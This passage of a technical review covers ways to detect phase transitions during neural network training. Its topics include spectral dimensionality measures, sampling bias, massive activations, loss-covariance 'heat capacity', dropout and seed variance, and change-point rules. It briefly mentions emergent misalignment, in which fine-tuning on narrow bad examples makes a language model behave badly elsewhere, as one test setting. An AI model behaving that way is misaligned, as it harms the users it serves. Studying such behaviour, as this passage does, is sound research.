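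The participation ratio depends more on the largest eigenvalues because it squares them, while small eigenvalues contribute more to the effective rank. The participation ratio also takes less computation, because the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries of Σ and can be found without computing the eigenvalues. Li and colleagues call the effective rank RankMe. Xu calls it the "participation ratio", though the formula in the paper is exp(H).

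Normalized entropy gives the same information as effective rank on a scale from 0 to 1, but it can make changes look small. Truong and colleagues observed a drop in normalized entropy from 0.78 to 0.61 between the start of training and generalization. For 128 units, this is a drop in effective rank from 44 to 19.

The decay exponent α is the negative of the slope of a straight line fitted to the eigenvalues on a log-log plot. A larger α means that the variance is more concentrated. Li and colleagues report it alongside effective rank, as does *Logic Before Language* (2026), a study of pretraining on formal derivations. It suits spectra that follow a power law over a long range. With only five eigenvalues, or with one far larger than the rest, the fitted line doesn't describe the spectrum meaningfully, and α depends on which eigenvalues the analyst includes.

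When the inputs fall into classes, the total variance is the sum of the variance of the class means (between-class) and the average variance around them (within-class). In the earlier example of two units and four inputs, if the first two inputs form one class and the last two another, both parts are 2.5 at checkpoint A. At checkpoint B, the between-class part is 4.5 and the within-class part is 0.5, so the ratio of between-class to within-class variance rises from 1 to 9 while the total stays at 5.

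The classes needn't be correct answers. Song and colleagues treat each document as a class. They take the offset δ between a document's mean vector and the mean of the others, and the covariance C of the tokens within the document, and compute

u = |δ|²/√(tr C²),

where tr stands for the sum of the diagonal entries. Dividing u by the square root of the participation ratio of C turns it into the simpler ratio of the squared offset to the within-document variance. In their eight fully trained models, typical values in the later layers were u = 1.08 and a participation ratio of 117, so the squared offset was only about a tenth of the within-document variance.

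All these summaries ignore which inputs go where. Two checkpoints could have identical eigenvalues although the network had rearranged its inputs completely. To catch this, an analyst compares successive checkpoints input by input. If X and Y hold the centered activations at two checkpoints, with one row per input, a common measure is linear centered kernel alignment,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²/(‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

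where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator is squared, so it is simply the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX. It is 1 when the two clouds of points differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale. For checkpoints A and B it is 0.78. CKA naturally falls as checkpoints get further apart, so with Pythia's uneven spacing a dip may show only that more training separates one pair than the next.

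Rotating the activations, which means replacing the units with an equal number of perpendicular combinations of them, changes the variances of individual units but none of the measures in this group. Multiplying all activations by the same number changes only the total variance. Multiplying each unit by its own number can change all of the measures. Standardizing every unit to variance 1 rescales the units in this way, and it gives units that barely respond to the input the same variance as the most active ones.

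### Sampling error

Even for pure noise, a finite probe set gives an uneven spectrum. Suppose 128 units vary independently, each with a true variance of 1. All the true eigenvalues are 1 and the true participation ratio is 128. With 512 inputs, chance correlations spread the measured eigenvalues over the Marchenko–Pastur range, which for large matrices runs from

(1 − √(d/N))² to (1 + √(d/N))².

Here d/N is 1/4, so the measured eigenvalues range from 0.25 to 2.25. The largest is nine times the smallest even though the true variance is the same in every direction. An eigenvalue of 4 in such a layer would therefore be evidence of structure, but an eigenvalue of 2 would not. This test assumes that the inputs are independent and that the other directions have equal variances, and the second assumption is false in a trained network.

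The same chance correlations lower the counts of directions. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximate rule for the participation ratio (PR):

1/measured PR ≈ 1/inputs + 1/units + 1/true PR.

The rule assumes that the recorded units are a sample from a much larger population, as in brain recordings. Someone who records a whole layer and is interested only in that layer can drop the middle term. For the noise example, the participation ratio is then 1/(1/512 + 1/128), or about 102, compared with a true value of 128. The effective rank is less affected, at about 113.

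This is a bias, so repeating the measurement with another 512 inputs would give about 102 again. The bias is roughly the same at every checkpoint if the spectrum stays the same, but when the spectrum changes, the bias shrinks the measured differences between checkpoints. If the true participation ratio rises from 100 to 500, the measured one rises only from 84 to 253. The bias hardly matters for strongly concentrated spectra, where a true value of 20 is measured as 19.

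The problem gets worse when there are fewer inputs than units. The mean-centered activations from N inputs span at most N − 1 directions. In a layer of 2,048 noisy units with 512 inputs, at least 1,537 eigenvalues are exactly zero and the rest lie between about 1 and 9. The participation ratio is about 410, a fifth of the true value. For this reason, Truong and colleagues require more inputs than units. Li and colleagues used 15,000 texts, about three times the 5,120 units in the largest Pythia model.

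Chun and colleagues also correct the participation ratio for bias when there are few inputs. The ratio divides one average over pairs of inputs by another, and the bias comes from terms that pair an input with itself, so their estimator leaves those terms out. They tested it on Llama 3, with 4,096 units and 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the usual formula gave values that were much too low, while the corrected formula's values hardly changed. The usual formula still showed the broad rise and fall across layers, but it hid finer features. *Eigenvectors of some large sample covariance matrix ensembles* (2009) derives a correction for the eigenvalues themselves, which divides each one by a factor that depends on where it lies in the spectrum. In simulations, this correction helped a great deal even with small samples.

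Counting tokens as if they were independent inputs is a more common mistake. Tokens from one text share a subject and a style, so their activations are correlated. In a simple model where any two tokens of the same text have correlation ρ and each text supplies m tokens, N tokens have the same effect on the participation ratio as

N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ²)

independent ones. A hundred texts of 500 tokens provide 50,000 tokens. With ρ = 0.3, they are worth about 1,100.

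Li and colleagues avoided the problem by taking one token per text, but this requires many more texts. Song and colleagues instead used all the tokens and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole documents. Resampling single tokens would give error bars that are far too narrow.

### Massive activations

A few activations in a language model's residual stream are far larger than the rest. An activation is commonly defined as massive if its value is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median, a definition quoted in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025). Massive activations usually occur in a few fixed units, at the first token or at punctuation and line breaks, and hardly depend on the text's content.

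Massive activations are absent at the start of training. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median during the training of nine Pythia models. In the middle layers of the larger models, the ratio rose quickly at first, then more and more slowly until training ended. In the first few and last few layers, it peaked within the first 60,000 steps and then declined. At the end of training, the highest ratio was 83 in the smallest model (14 million parameters) and about 3,200 in the largest (12 billion).

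Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* seems to contradict this, because it reports that the largest values in the smaller Pythia models rise, peak and then slowly decline. But Conjecture measured the values themselves rather than their ratio to the median, and McClendon and colleagues found that the ratio can keep rising while the massive activation shrinks, because the median shrinks faster. Merrill's *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* (2024) reports that in a 7-billion-parameter model, typical activations shrank during training while a few outliers grew, mostly in the earliest layers.

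The units that carry the massive activations differ between runs. McClendon and colleagues compared three 410-million-parameter Pythia runs with different seeds, and no unit ranked in the top three in more than one run. The units can also change within a run. In a smaller model, the largest activation moved from unit 221 to unit 308 and then to unit 207 before it settled at about step 5,000. An analyst who deletes the units that are largest at the end of training will therefore miss others that were largest early on, when clean data is needed to screen for induction heads.

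A different architecture is also unlikely to remove the problem. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested models with a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the massive activations formed again inside that channel. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that, in several kinds of network, massive activations typically arise in early layers and persist because the residual stream carries them forward. The same collapse in effective rank across twenty layers may therefore be a single event.

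### What one enormous value does to a covariance matrix

Take a layer of 2,048 units that vary independently with variance 1, and a large probe set of texts with 512 tokens each. Now let a single unit have the value 1,000 at the first token of every text. This adds

1,000² × (1/512) × (511/512) ≈ 1,949

to that unit's variance, nearly as much as all the other units have together. One number among the million or so that the layer computes for each text reduces the participation ratio from 2,048 to about 4.

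| Treatment | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Massive value left in | 4.2 | 99 |
| Every token vector scaled to the same length | 2,032 | 2,044 |
| First token removed | 2,048 | 2,048 |

The choice of tokens matters as much as the treatment. If the probe set contains only first tokens, the value of 1,000 is constant, and subtracting the mean removes it. With only last tokens, the value seldom occurs, though it may appear when a text cut off at 512 tokens happens to end on a period or a line break.

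*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for the tokens of a single text, without subtracting the mean. Let c be the squared length of the first token's vector divided by the summed squared lengths of all the others. The largest direction has at least c/(c + 1) of the total squared length, and more if the other vectors point the same way. If the first vector is 100 times as long as each of 511 others, c is about 20 and the share is at least 95 percent.

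An intervention confirmed the cause. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the entropy of the spectrum normally falls to 0.02 in the middle layers. Removing one component's contribution to the first token in the first layer kept the entropy at about 0.5.

In two Pythia models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw the long first-token vectors and the drop in entropy appear together around step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. Howe first found a well-developed copying ability in Pythia at the same checkpoint. If a covariance matrix includes first tokens, someone screening for induction heads could therefore see it collapse just when copying appears, but for a different reason. The two events need not coincide. In OLMo 1B, Xu found the induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but most heads began to favor the first token only between 117 and 264 billion.

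### Trimming and normalizing

Song and colleagues discard the first 16 tokens and the last token of each document, and then any token whose vector is more than eight times as long as the median. Excluding tokens by position is safe, but excluding them by length can distort a comparison across training, because no token may exceed the limit at an early checkpoint and several may exceed it later. Dropping those tokens changes the probe set and can produce a jump in the curve. An analyst can avoid this by applying one list of excluded tokens at every checkpoint, though during a live run the list has to come from an earlier run or from fixed positions.

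Scaling every token vector to the same length keeps all the tokens and needs no threshold. It works well in the example because the token with the massive value then has the same weight as each of the other 511. It works less well when many tokens have large activations. It doesn't help when a unit is large at every token and varies only slightly relative to its size, because that unit still dominates every vector after scaling.

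Trimming can also hide a real change, because the appearance of massive activations is itself an abrupt shift in how the network uses attention. Someone looking for any kind of reorganization may want to detect it. It therefore helps to track the ratio of the largest activation to the median as a separate curve, and to compute the covariance both with and without the affected tokens. If the effective rank drops only when those tokens are included, the drop reflects a few values and isn't evidence of a change in how the network represents the rest of the text.

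## Measuring fluctuations across training steps, dropout samples and seeds

The summaries above each describe a single checkpoint, so they cannot show the growing fluctuations expected from critical slowing down. To measure fluctuations, an analyst can track activations on the same inputs across training steps, perturb a single checkpoint, or compare runs with different random seeds.

### Covariance of losses over a window of steps

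Hennick and Corlouer's 2026 method follows the loss on each probe example as training proceeds. It uses losses, not activations, so its results don't show that activations would give the same warning. It works as follows:

1. Choose n probe examples and keep them for the whole run.
2. At regular intervals, pass them through the network and record the n losses separately.
3. Keep the latest W records, discarding the oldest whenever a new one arrives.
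4. For each pair of examples i and j, compute the covariance of their losses over the window, Cᵢⱼ = average of (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄ᵢ)(ℓⱼ − ℓ̄ⱼ), where the bars denote means over the window.
5. Find the eigenvalues of C, then track their variance and their participation ratio.

Hennick and Corlouer call the variance of the eigenvalues the spectral heat capacity. In physics, heat capacity measures how much a system's energy fluctuates, and it often peaks at a phase transition. The method takes little compute because it needs only the network's outputs on the probe set. For the first few training steps, when there are too few steps to form a window, a second version computes the covariance over small random changes to the current weights.

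Suppose the losses on 100 probe examples fluctuate independently, each with variance 0.01. All the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 0.01, the heat capacity is zero and the participation ratio is 100. Now suppose that 20 of the losses also gain a shared fluctuation of variance 0.01. One eigenvalue rises to 0.21, the heat capacity rises to 0.0004 and the participation ratio falls to 27, while the average variance of the losses rises by only a fifth.

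Hennick and Corlouer expect this pattern before a new ability appears. Unlike a memorized answer, an ability affects many examples at once, so the optimizer should start moving in a direction that changes all their losses together before it has gone far enough for the ability to work. They derive conditions under which the heat capacity rises before a transition, but make no such claim for the participation ratio, which they use to describe the kind of transition. A single direction dominates from the start if the heat capacity rises first, whereas if the participation ratio rises first, fluctuations have grown along many directions together and one of them dominates later.

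The two statistics overlap more than this suggests. If T is the total variance of the losses and PR the participation ratio, then

heat capacity = (T²/n)(1/PR − 1/n).

The heat capacity therefore rises when the fluctuations become more coordinated, but larger fluctuations alone also raise it. Doubling every fluctuation multiplies the heat capacity by sixteen and leaves the participation ratio (PR) unchanged. Changing the learning rate or batch size can have this effect, so it's safer to plot T and PR separately.

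A short window also produces a spurious heat capacity. With 100 examples and only 50 independent records, chance correlations among the independent losses in the earlier example would give a value of about 0.0002, half of what the shared fluctuation produced. Records taken a few steps apart aren't independent, which makes the problem worse.

### Four tests on known transitions

Hennick and Corlouer tested the method on deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads, and emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on narrow examples of bad behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In each setting, they located the transition directly and checked where the heat capacity spiked relative to it. They report that the heat capacity worked as an early signal in all four settings with essentially no tuning. In the deep linear networks, the losses began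 to fluctuate together before the network amplified the direction it was about to learn.

According to Howe, they don't report how long before a transition the heat capacity spikes, how often it spikes when no transition follows, or how it compares with simpler baselines. A warning ten steps ahead and one ten thousand steps ahead would both count as successes.

Howe insists on this because one of Howe's own signals raised false alarms. The signal was a spectral statistic that needed no labels, not the heat capacity, and it had a validated lead of 34,200 steps on grokking runs. In a later confirmation test with rules fixed in advance, it raised alarms on new runs that never generalized.

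All four transitions were also known beforehand, which makes it easier to choose the probe set. The method can detect only changes that affect the losses on its probe examples. Hennick and Corlouer accept this limitation but argue that it applies to any interpretable way of detecting transitions. They compare it with quantum chemistry, where a calculation with badly chosen basis functions can miss the breaking of a chemical bond. A modest random sample covers most of what can change in a small arithmetic task but not in a large language model, and they leave open how to choose a better sample for language models.

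Another objection is that one eigenvalue might outgrow the others even when the network learns a skill gradually, since the argument about shared fluctuations doesn't require learning to be abrupt. A spike in the heat capacity therefore isn't in itself evidence of a phase transition. A higher alarm threshold might separate fast learning from slow, but somebody would have to set it. For some purposes this isn't a defect, because anyone worried about a hazardous ability may want to know about it even if it develops slowly.

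### A steady trend looks like a fluctuation

Arithmetic supports the objection about gradual learning. If a loss falls by s at every step of a window of w steps, its values are spread evenly over a range of length sw. The variance of evenly spread values is the square of their range divided by 12, so the window has variance

s²w²/12

without any fluctuation at all. A loss that falls by 0.0001 nats per step over 1,000 steps falls by 0.1 in total and has a variance of 0.00083. A real fluctuation with a standard deviation of 0.02 contributes only half as much. Doubling the window quadruples the variance from the trend.

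The effect on the covariance matrix is larger still, because losses that fall together have a high covariance. For 100 probe examples:

| Losses over the window | Variance of each loss | Largest eigenvalue | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fluctuations only | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 100 |
| The same, plus a common steady fall | 0.0012 | 0.084 | 2.2 |

One eigenvalue is now about 200 times as large as the others, even though the network has only been learning steadily. This happens because the covariance formula subtracts each loss's mean over the window but not its trend.

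A trend might even account for an early signal in deep linear networks. In the noise-free equation dw/dt = 2w(a − w) for a two-layer network, the loss is proportional to (a − w)², and it falls fastest when the network has learned a third of the component. When the network has learned only a tenth, 81 percent of the loss remains, but the variance of the loss due to the trend over a short window has reached 30 percent of its peak. The variance can therefore rise before most of the fall in loss, even without noise. This rise gives some advance warning, but so does the slope of the loss curve for the same examples.

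The usual remedy is to fit a straight line to each loss within the window and subtract it. This removes a steady trend completely, but not a sudden drop. If a loss falls abruptly by h in the middle of the window, a variance of h²/16 remains after the subtraction. For a drop of 1 nat that is 0.0625, over 150 times the variance of the fluctuations in the table. The statistic then rises sharply because the transition has entered the window. Plotting each value at the center of its window makes this rise appear to begin half a window too early, so each value should be plotted at the last step it uses.

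### Saved checkpoints are too far apart

Recording often and keeping the window short avoids most of these problems, but it requires access to the run while it is going on. Saved checkpoints can be too far apart for their fluctuations to be correlated. Each training step multiplies a small displacement by (1 − ηh), where η is the learning rate and h the curvature, so the correlation between displacements k steps apart is (1 − ηh)ᵏ.

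| ηh | Recovery time in steps | Correlation after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

With ηh = 0.01, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart are practically uncorrelated. If the curvature then halves, recovery takes twice as long, and a screen for slowing down should detect this. Records 100 steps apart would show it clearly, but the correlation between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart rises only to 0.007. A complete Pythia run has 143 checkpoints at that spacing, and even if conditions stayed constant throughout, a correlation computed from all of them would have a sampling error of about 0.08.

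No statistic computed from saved checkpoints can show slowing down at these recovery times. Variance is in principle easier to measure than correlation from widely spaced checkpoints, because uncorrelated values give the most information about it. But ten checkpoints give a variance with a standard error of nearly 50 percent, so a doubling would hardly stand out. They also span about 10,000 steps, over which a loss that falls by only 0.00001 nats per step has a trend variance of 0.00083, the same as in the example above.

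### Perturbing a single checkpoint

An analyst can avoid the problem of checkpoint spacing by perturbing a checkpoint and measuring the response. Training trends don't affect this measurement because training has stopped.

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) sample many sets of weights near those of a trained network. Their sampler takes noisy gradient steps that favor low loss, with an added pull toward the starting point. The loss kernel is the covariance between the losses on pairs of examples across these samples. Hennick and Corlouer generalized it by using the weights that the optimizer passes through during training instead. In a network that had learned addition and division modulo 97, covariances between an addition problem and a division problem clustered narrowly around zero, while those within each task were much larger. This supports the idea that losses vary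 together when examples depend on the same mechanisms in the network. In an image classifier, the kernel had no coherent structure at the start of training. It later separated animals from objects, and later still grouped dogs separately.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, explain why such covariances should peak during an abrupt change. Suppose the sampled weights fall into two groups, an old solution and a new one, with a fraction π in the new one. Let Δᵢ be the difference in average loss on example i between the two. The switch between solutions then adds

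π(1 − π)ΔᵢΔⱼ

to the covariance of examples i and j. The added term is largest when π is one half, and largest for the examples on which the two solutions differ most. It can therefore point to what the network is learning, which a single summary number can't. The samples must reach both solutions, however, and the pull towards the checkpoint may prevent this if the solutions lie far apart.

Lee and colleagues tested the prediction on a two-layer linear network that learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. The covariances peaked as the network began to learn each new distinction. The researchers also retrained the network with one example left out for a short period, which changed the losses on the other examples most when that period coincided with the peak. This is good evidence that the peak marks a real stage of learning, but the stage is already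 under way by then, so the peak isn't an early warning.

Dropout is a disturbance that takes less computation. It sets a random selection of units to zero each time the network processes an input. Engineers normally use it in training to make networks more robust, but an analyst can also apply it to a saved checkpoint. Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, did this with a small network that learned addition modulo 53, in which sums wrap around to 0 after 52. At each checkpoint, they held the weights fixed, ran the test set through the network 100 times with 30 percent dropout, and computed the variance of the 100 accuracies. The variance was negligible while the network was only memorizing, rose rapidly when it began to generalize, and returned almost to zero once generalization was complete.

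They also varied the dropout rate. At about 1,000 epochs, when test accuracy had begun to rise, even a little dropout reduced it. By about 1,500 epochs, the network depended less on any particular unit, so rates below 20 percent made almost no difference, and accuracy stayed fairly high until half the units were dropped.

Salah and Yevick call the rise in variance a precursor of grokking, but by their own description it begins when generalization does. Some of the peak also follows from measuring the variance of accuracy. If dropout makes the network answer each of K test problems correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the variance of the accuracy is p(1 − p)/K. This is zero when every answer is wrong or every answer is right, so it must peak in between. Computing the variance of the loss on each example would avoid this problem, because the loss can vary even when the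 answer stays wrong. Dropout also does not measure slowing down, because the weights are fixed and no restoring force acts on them between passes.

### Why variance across seeds peaks at one half

The same expression governs variance across seeds. Train many copies of a network that differ only in their seeds, and score each 1 if it has an ability and 0 if it doesn't. If a fraction p have it, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p):

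| Fraction with the ability | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance across seeds | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0 |

The variance across runs peaks when half the runs have the ability. With a graded score, the variance is the average variance within the two groups, runs with the ability and runs without it, plus p(1 − p) times the squared gap between their means, where p is the fraction of runs with the ability.

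In Howe's 30 runs, which all learned to copy but at different times, the fraction that could copy went from 0 to 1. The variance across runs was therefore zero until the first run learned to copy, so it could not have given advance warning for that run. It would have given advance warning for the slower runs, but only because faster runs had already learned.

Timing often varies only modestly across seeds. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reran ten grokking setups with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the grokking time was typically 8 percent of its mean, but it reached 18 percent in a setup close to the boundary where the network may not generalize within the 150,000 steps allowed.

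The fraction may also stay between 0 and 1 permanently. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) trained 1,000 networks on one task, and 177 finished with a test accuracy of at least 95 percent. With p = 0.177, the variance across seeds is 0.146, and it would stay there however long training continued. Of those 177 runs, only 105 also had a long plateau followed by a concentrated rise, and the main analysis used 30 of the 105. That selection is reasonable for studying the mechanism, but testing a screen only on such runs would not show how it performs on the 823 that ended below 95 percent.

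Training runs with the same seed can still have different outcomes. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found that in 12,000-parameter networks, for a sixth of the seeds, whether the network generalized depended on the order in which the computer added numbers, which affects only rounding. The paper recommends reporting success rates over many seeds, recording the device and the number of processor threads, and treating a dramatic transition in a single run as a hypothesis.

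### Random emergence in language models

Language models show the same variation. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. One task was to complete the second copy of a string that had already appeared in full. They counted the ability as present once the model's most probable next token was correct. The checkpoint at which this first happened varied widely between seeds. Some of the smaller models never acquired the ability, while all ten runs did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also acquired it earlier on average.

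Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighboring checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention. When they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, they recovered most of the improvement. The jump appears in a continuous probability, so it is not just an effect of right-or-wrong scoring. Its duration is less certain because most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

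This seems to conflict with Howe's finding that copying appeared at the same checkpoint in all five Pythia runs. The difference may be partly due to the tests. Howe averaged over repeated random sequences, while Baherwani and colleagues used one example at a time and found that the timing varied even between examples of the same task. Howe's checkpoints could also hide differences in timing, because the change falls between steps 512 and 1,000. If the five runs differed by a factor of 1.3, as Howe's small models did, they could have acquired the ability anywhere from step 650 to step 850 and still appear simultaneous.

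*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) varied model size instead of training time. The researchers trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, success and failure. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped suddenly from failure to success, although the fraction of successful runs rose gradually. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

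Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and output layer, then trained it further with 80 seeds on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most runs failed to produce valid answers. At 10 percent the runs divided into two groups, and above 20 percent all 80 performed at around chance level or better. With a model three times as large, all runs reached that level at 10 percent.

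Seed variance can give a kind of early notice that a task is learnable, though across model sizes and not within a run. In the addition task, the two clusters appeared abruptly at a certain minimum size, when most networks still failed. Someone who trained many networks at each size would have seen the variance rise from zero and known that networks of that size could learn the task, while someone who trained only one would probably have concluded that it was out of reach. A developer who can afford only one large run can train many small models instead. This can show that a given design is able to acquire an ability, but when the large run will acquire it still depends on that run's seed.

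## Deciding whether a change in the curve is a transition

The statistic fluctuates throughout training, so detecting a transition requires a rule for deciding which changes to flag, and at which step. Every rule assumes something about how the statistic behaves when there is no transition. Training curves tend to violate these assumptions because nearby values are correlated, the mean drifts, and the noise level changes with the learning rate.

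### Thresholds, windows, change-points and trends

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, such as flagging any change of more than 5 percent between records. This works only if the noise stays the same size throughout the run. If the noise is independent from record to record and has a standard deviation of 2 percent, the difference between two records has a standard deviation of 2.8 percent, and 7.7 percent of comparisons exceed the threshold by chance. Some detectors, including one for loss spikes, adapt to the noise by setting the threshold at a multiple of the recent median deviation.

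A rolling-window rule compares the current value with the highest of the last several records, so it can catch a drop spread over more than one record. Longer windows need higher thresholds, because the highest of ten independent normal values is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of fifty is 2.2 above. The rule also can't distinguish a sudden drop from a steady decline. If a statistic loses 2.5 percent per checkpoint, it will trigger an alarm set at a 20 percent drop after nine checkpoints.

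Change-point detection looks for a lasting shift. A common version for live use is CUSUM, which adds up deviations. If z is the latest value in standard deviations from its normal mean, the rule updates a running sum S to

max(0, S + z − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when S passes a limit, often 5. Subtracting 0.5 each time keeps S near zero while nothing changes. After an upward shift of one standard deviation, S grows by about 0.5 per record and reaches the limit in roughly ten. When the analyst watches for shifts in both directions, independent normal noise causes a false alarm about once in 465 records. Positive autocorrelation makes false alarms much more frequent, because one high value tends to bring several more.

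Other change-point methods, such as PELT, need the whole curve. PELT usually divides the curve into segments to minimize the sum of squared deviations from each segment's mean, plus a penalty for each break. This assumes that the curve is flat between breaks and that the noise is independent. Splitting a straight ramp in the middle removes three quarters of its squared deviation, so PELT can report a change-point even when the curve changes at a constant rate.

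*The Ignition Index* (2026) applies the change-point algorithm PELT to 19 roughly log-spaced checkpoints of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The statistic comes from curves fitted to the accuracy of simple classifiers at successive layers. PELT placed a change-point at step 256, where the mean rose from 39.6 to 66.0. Step 256 is the tenth of the 19 checkpoints, and PELT would also have placed a change-point near the middle of a steady ramp, so the sharp rise in the values is better evidence than the change-point. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses the same family of methods to date when a model begins to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. It trims both ends of each curve to avoid edge effects, so it cannot detect a change there.

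Kendall's tau measures a trend. It is the number of rising pairs of values minus the number of falling pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It equals 1 for a curve that always rises, even if the total rise is tiny, and it doesn't show when a change happened. For 50 independent values without a trend, tau exceeds 0.16 only 5 percent of the time. But analysts usually apply it to a variance over a rolling window, and the values aren't independent because overlapping windows share data. Fifty windows of 100 records, each starting 10 records after the last, contain only about six windows' worth of separate data. With six independent values and no trend, the standard deviation of tau is 0.35, so a tau of 0.5 would be unremarkable.

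### Counting jumps in image classifiers

*Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets* (Jithendrakumar, 2026) uses a fixed threshold to count transitions. A transition is any change in class separability larger than 5 percent of its initial value, at any of four places in the network. Class separability is the between-class variance of the activations divided by their total variance, computed on 1,000 training images. The study fine-tuned three image classifiers, with 18, 50 and 101 layers, on four benchmarks, for a total of 75 runs.

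Runs with more transitions had lower test accuracy. The correlation was strong on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, weaker on the harder TinyImageNet, and nearly absent on CIFAR-10-C, which tests the classifiers on corrupted images.

| Benchmark | Runs | Count and accuracy | Depth and accuracy | Count and accuracy, architecture held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | −0.84 | −0.93 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15 | −0.87 | −0.86 | −0.26 |
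| TinyImageNet | 15 | −0.45 | −0.87 | −0.11 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 15 | −0.19 | −0.31 | −0.24 |

The last column is evidence against using the transition count to predict accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the 18-layer network averaged 0.7 transitions and the 101-layer network 8.7, and the deeper network also scored lower. Among runs of the same architecture, the count had no significant relationship with accuracy on any benchmark. Jithendrakumar gives more weight to a milder correction that assumes depth has a linear effect. With that correction, the correlation on CIFAR-100 is −0.69, but it is based on 15 runs.

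The deeper networks may not have jumped at all. Jithendrakumar measured separability every five epochs in runs of 50, which allows at most about nine transitions, so the deepest network was close to the maximum. A drift of just over 1 percent of the initial value per epoch would be counted as a transition at every measurement. The 2 percent noise of the earlier example, if independent at the four places, would also produce about 2.5 transitions over nine comparisons in a network that never changed. Jithendrakumar did not try other thresholds, and the saved records don't include the separability curves needed to try them afterwards.

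### Regimes from activation similarity

McEntire (2026), in *Leap+Verify*, used two thresholds to sort training into three regimes. The aim was to speed up training by predicting the weights several steps ahead, which should work only when the network is changing in a regular way. Every 50 steps, McEntire passed 100 fixed sentences through the network and joined the final-layer activations into one long vector **a**. The similarity of successive vectors is their cosine,

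s = **a**(t)·**a**(t − 50) / (|**a**(t)| |**a**(t − 50)|),

which is 1 when they point the same way. Training counted as stable when s was above the upper threshold, chaotic when it was below the lower one, and in transition in between. Because the formula doesn't subtract a mean, a few large, constant activations would keep s near 1 whatever the others did.

McEntire trained two language models from scratch for 2,000 steps, with five seeds each. Of the 40 checkpoints in a run, the first has no predecessor to compare with. The rest divided as follows, on average:

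| Model | Chaotic | Transition | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 1.6 | 24.0 | 13.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 25.6 | 12.4 | 1.0 |

McEntire reports that the boundary between the chaotic and transition regimes fell at the same place in every seed to within 50 steps, the spacing of the checkpoints. However, all the seeds shared a learning-rate schedule, and smaller updates make successive checkpoints more alike. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in Pythia models, where the change in representations between checkpoints peaked near step 2,000, at the end of the learning-rate warm-up, and then declined roughly with the schedule. Runs at a constant learning rate would show how much of the agreement between seeds comes from the schedule.

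The labels had some practical value. In GPT-2, extending the weights' recent path five steps in a straight line improved the validation loss at 24 percent of stable checkpoints, compared with 9 percent of those in transition. But McEntire made no predictions at chaotic checkpoints, so the experiment doesn't test whether prediction fails there. The thresholds also came from GPT-2, and McEntire notes that larger models may need different ones.

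### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model represents training as a sequence of a few discrete states. Within a state, the recorded statistics vary around fixed averages, independently at each checkpoint, and the probability of moving to another state depends only on the current state. A steady trend violates these assumptions, and the model will divide it into discrete states.

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (2023), Hu, Chen and colleagues fitted such models to training runs, mostly with 40 seeds per task. Their 14 statistics described the weights, such as their average size and variance, so the results don't show what activations would reveal. They chose the number of states with a criterion that penalizes complexity. In a network learning addition modulo 113, all runs began in the same state and reached low loss in the same later state, but slow runs passed through "detour"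 states that fast runs skipped. Adding a normalization layer and reducing the batch size removed the detours and made learning about 30 times faster.

These states don't always correspond to abrupt changes in behavior. Forty image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 all passed through the same series of states, although Hu and colleagues describe their learning as smooth. By contrast, the network trained on modular addition abruptly memorized its training examples without leaving its initial state.

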